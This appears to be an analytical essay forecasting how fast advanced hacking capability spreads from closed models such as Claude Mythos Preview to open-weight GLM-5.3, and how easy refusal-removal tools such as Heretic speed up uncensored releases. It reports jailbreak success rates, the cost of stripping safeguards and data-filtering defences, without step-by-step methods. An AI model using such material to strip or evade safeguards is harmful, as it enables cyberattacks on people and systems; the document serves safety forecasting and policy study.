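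The starting date is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considers the first model able to do this, and offered it only to selected defenders (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026, a German news article).

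A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. They conclude that it has strong capabilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview but was released without meaningful safeguards. In simulated misuse, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

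According to the summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Mythos Preview built working attacks on known browser flaws in 14% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 12%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On a harder test with 100 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%, GLM-5.3 in 4% and GLM-5.2 in none. AISI had warned that its results for GLM-5.2 did not show whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump in ability. GLM-5.3's weights came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2's.

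Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open release is dangerous. However, Z.ai itself wrote that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected, and CAISI ranked it the strongest open-weight model for hacking.

The first report of modified versions is Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), which reported on 30 September that versions without restrictions were already circulating. This news summary is weak evidence because AI agents wrote it and nobody read it before publication. The versions could also have appeared weeks before that date.

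| Delay | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Open lag | 7 April to 28 August 2026 | 143 |
| Modification | 28 August to 30 September at the latest | 0 to 33 |
| Repackaging | No date on record | Probably a few |
| Adoption, on rented computers | Possible immediately | About 0 |
| Adoption, on home graphics cards | Up to about April 2027 | Up to 222 from 28 August |

For people willing to rent computers, the open lag accounts for most of the delay, making up 143 of 176 days (81%) even assuming the longest possible time for modification. If hobbyists had been twice as fast, the total would have fallen by at most 17 days.

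Hardware is the main constraint for people at home. KIberblick reports that running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card has, so most hobbyists have to wait for a smaller model with the same skill. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best closed models within a year. The date in the table is therefore one year after 7 April 2026. This part of the estimate is shaky because the finding concerns general ability and predates models of this kind. The wait could also be shorter, because GLM-5.3 has a lighter variant, Flash, which according to Le Fil IA built a reliable browser attack for about $20 at Z.ai's prices.

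The length of the open lag also depends on the starting date. Barry's comparison matches GLM-5.3 with closed models from around February, which would lengthen the lag to at least 180 days and make it even more dominant. Counting only from when a closed model of this kind went on general sale would make the lag shorter than 143 days.

The longest delays in a capability's spread end when a company releases a model, first a large one and later a small one. Hobbyists control the shorter delays in between. Companies' release plans are therefore more useful for forecasting dates than community activity on Reddit or Hugging Face.

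Defenders can use the open lag to prepare, which is one reason AISI measures it. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. But finding vulnerabilities helps only if the fixes reach users in time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

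None of these dates shows when harm will follow. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open models. The observation is limited evidence, because the weights had been out for only 39 days and investigators often can't tell which model, if any, an attacker used.

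### Does easier refusal removal bring the date forward?

One hypothesis is that making refusals easier to remove greatly increases how many people have a model that doesn't refuse, but hardly changes when the first such model appears. Adding up the delays supports the second claim, because a better tool can save at most the time that modification used to take. If a program cut modification time from ten days to one, a total delay of 160 days would fall to 151, or by about 6%.

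The history of uncensored models supports the same conclusion. Popular model families already had uncensored versions before Heretic appeared, so it can't have made those first versions arrive sooner. The number of producers and models grew afterwards.

Still, an increase in uncensored models does not necessarily mean that more people have one. If 20 makers remove the refusals from the same popular model, users have more versions to choose from, but one would have been enough. Applications built on uncensored models had also begun to multiply some months before Heretic appeared. The first half of the hypothesis is therefore well supported for makers but only plausible for users.

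The two halves are also connected. Suppose we want to forecast when 10,000 people will have a model that has a certain skill and doesn't refuse to use it. If 100 people a day obtain one, that takes 100 days. If easier refusal removal raises the rate to 300 a day, it takes about 33 days, roughly two months sooner, even if the first version appears on the same day.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by comparing popular models released in the year before Heretic with those released in the year after. The hypothesis predicts a small change in the wait for the first uncensored version and a large change in the number of accounts that publish one. If the wait fell from two months to two days, the hypothesis would be wrong, at least for models that people couldn't simply jailbreak.

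### A forecast that would have failed

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on the past, using only information available at the time. In the 22 months to the end of October 2025, producers published an average of about 89 original uncensored models a month. A forecast that extended this average would have predicted about 400 models over the next four and a half months. Producers published about 1,520, or 338 a month, which is 3.8 times the forecast.

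A straight average is a crude forecast because it ignores growth. If output had risen steadily from zero in January 2024 and still averaged 89 models a month, it would have reached about 178 a month by October 2025. Extending that line predicts an average of about 196 a month for the following period, and the actual figure was 1.7 times as high. Even this line probably overstates the earlier growth, since producers made only about 106 models without Heretic in November.

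Updating the forecast quickly would have helped more than fitting a better curve. About 238 originals appeared in November, and the average from December was about 367 a month. Using November's figure as the new forecast would have given an estimate too low by a factor of 1.5, compared with 4.1 for keeping the old average.

The forecast would have failed because one tool changed the rate, and a forecaster could not have predicted that from past uploads, however much data they had. They would have had to notice a new program on GitHub and guess that it would catch on, which few new programs do.

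More sophisticated methods have a similar weakness. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) adapts a method for predicting a scientific paper's citations. It describes each base model by how soon people start fine-tuning it, how long they continue and how attractive it is compared with other models. Monthly counts of fine-tunes follow a predictable course for most models but surge suddenly for a minority.

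This could help a company estimate interest in an ordinary release. But it treats each base model separately, whereas Heretic made it easier to modify many at once. The smooth curves also fit the sudden surges worst, and those surges matter most for safety.

### Which signs to watch

The hindcast suggests watching for changes in what people need to take part, such as skill, money or hardware. For refusal removal, a useful sign is the share of new models made with a tool that nobody was using a month earlier. Heretic's share rose from zero to more than half in one month. A forecaster who had decided in advance to abandon the old trend whenever a new tool's share passed, say, 20% would have done so by the end of November.

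Nobody knows how many false alarms such a rule would give. The rule could be tested on the summer of 2024, when the first abliteration code came out, but that would still make only two cases. The rule also depends on makers naming their tools, and it would miss a tool used only on private Discord servers.

Small models are a better guide to how many people can run a capable model than the most capable open models are. Someone worried about the capability in GLM-5.3 should regularly give the same tests to the best models that fit on a gaming card. If one of them passed, that would matter more to home users than the release of another model that needs 217 GB.

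A steep fall in the price of using a capability would let more people try it without any change in the number of models on Hugging Face. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also less capable, so these prices are not directly comparable.

Adoption is harder to track. *Economies of Open Intelligence* includes weekly download histories for 851,000 models up to August 2025, which researchers could use to measure how quickly interest moves from a base model to its modified and repackaged versions. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, but their timing may be more reliable than their totals, because a constant rate of automatic downloads would raise the total without changing when downloads peak.

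### Filtering the training data

Forecasting by adding up the delays assumes that a capability in closed models eventually reaches open ones, and that hobbyists can then get the open models to use it. Developers could prevent the first step by leaving the relevant material out of an open model's training data. Removing the model's refusals wouldn't add the missing knowledge.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% and doubled its failure rate. However, the previous model had scored only 33%, so the filtered model kept about five sixths of the improvement.

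It is still a reason not to use general scores to forecast particular skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the models Raschka lists, but that lag doesn't measure what Moonshot left out.

Filtering training data may work better for knowledge that is rare and separate from other knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without material related to biological threats. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up and use what had been filtered out.

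Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has much of the skill needed to exploit it. That may be why Moonshot's filter had a modest effect, though one company's result on one test isn't enough to confirm this.

Filtering also works only if the other leading developers do it, because a forecast depends on the first open model to have a capability. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how far behind the best unfiltered model is. If it usually trails by another six months, filtering by the others delays the capability's spread by about six months.

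### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers could instead try to make refusals difficult to remove. Most current safeguards no longer apply once someone downloads a model and runs it themselves. In August the journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are included in the weights, and AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse them easily. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

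If a refusal took specialists a year to remove, modification would become the longest delay in the forecast, and the date of the first version that complies would depend on progress in removal methods. The hypothesis about easier refusal removal would then be wrong, because a new tool could bring that date forward by months.

At present, forecasters can watch when developers publish weights and mostly ignore how hobbyists remove refusals. If models resisted that removal, forecasters would also need to know how many attempts had failed, and people seldom upload their failures. A month without an uncensored version might mean that the safeguard was holding, or just that nobody had tried. A developer could help by paying independent testers to attack the model before release and publishing how much time and money the testers spent.

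### Large models and short lives

Hardware requirements slow the spread of a capability but do not stop it. The average model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 was 17 times as large as in 2020, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. People who can't run a large model on their own hardware can rent computers or use a hosted copy, but the company providing these can refuse to run certain models or watch for misuse. A forecast for private, unsupervised use should therefore give a later date than one for use of any kind.

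Short lifetimes complicate the adoption term. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) offers two definitions that would suit hobbyists' models too. A model's time to peak is its age when usage is highest, and its lifespan is how long usage stays above half of that peak. If a model peaks at 1,000 users two weeks after release and has more than 500 from one week after release until seven weeks after, its time to peak is two weeks and its lifespan is six.

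Both measures are relative to a model's own peak, so they can be used to compare a popular model with an obscure one. For the same reason, they don't show how many people a capability has reached. A model with 20 users at its peak could have the same lifespan as one with 20,000.

Models' short lifetimes make forecasts for a single model unreliable, but they matter less for forecasting a capability, because the next model usually has it too. Counting everyone who uses any model above a given capability level would avoid treating a move to a newer model as a decline. It would also include people who keep an old model because it does what they want. This is important because an old model may be good enough for a harmful purpose.
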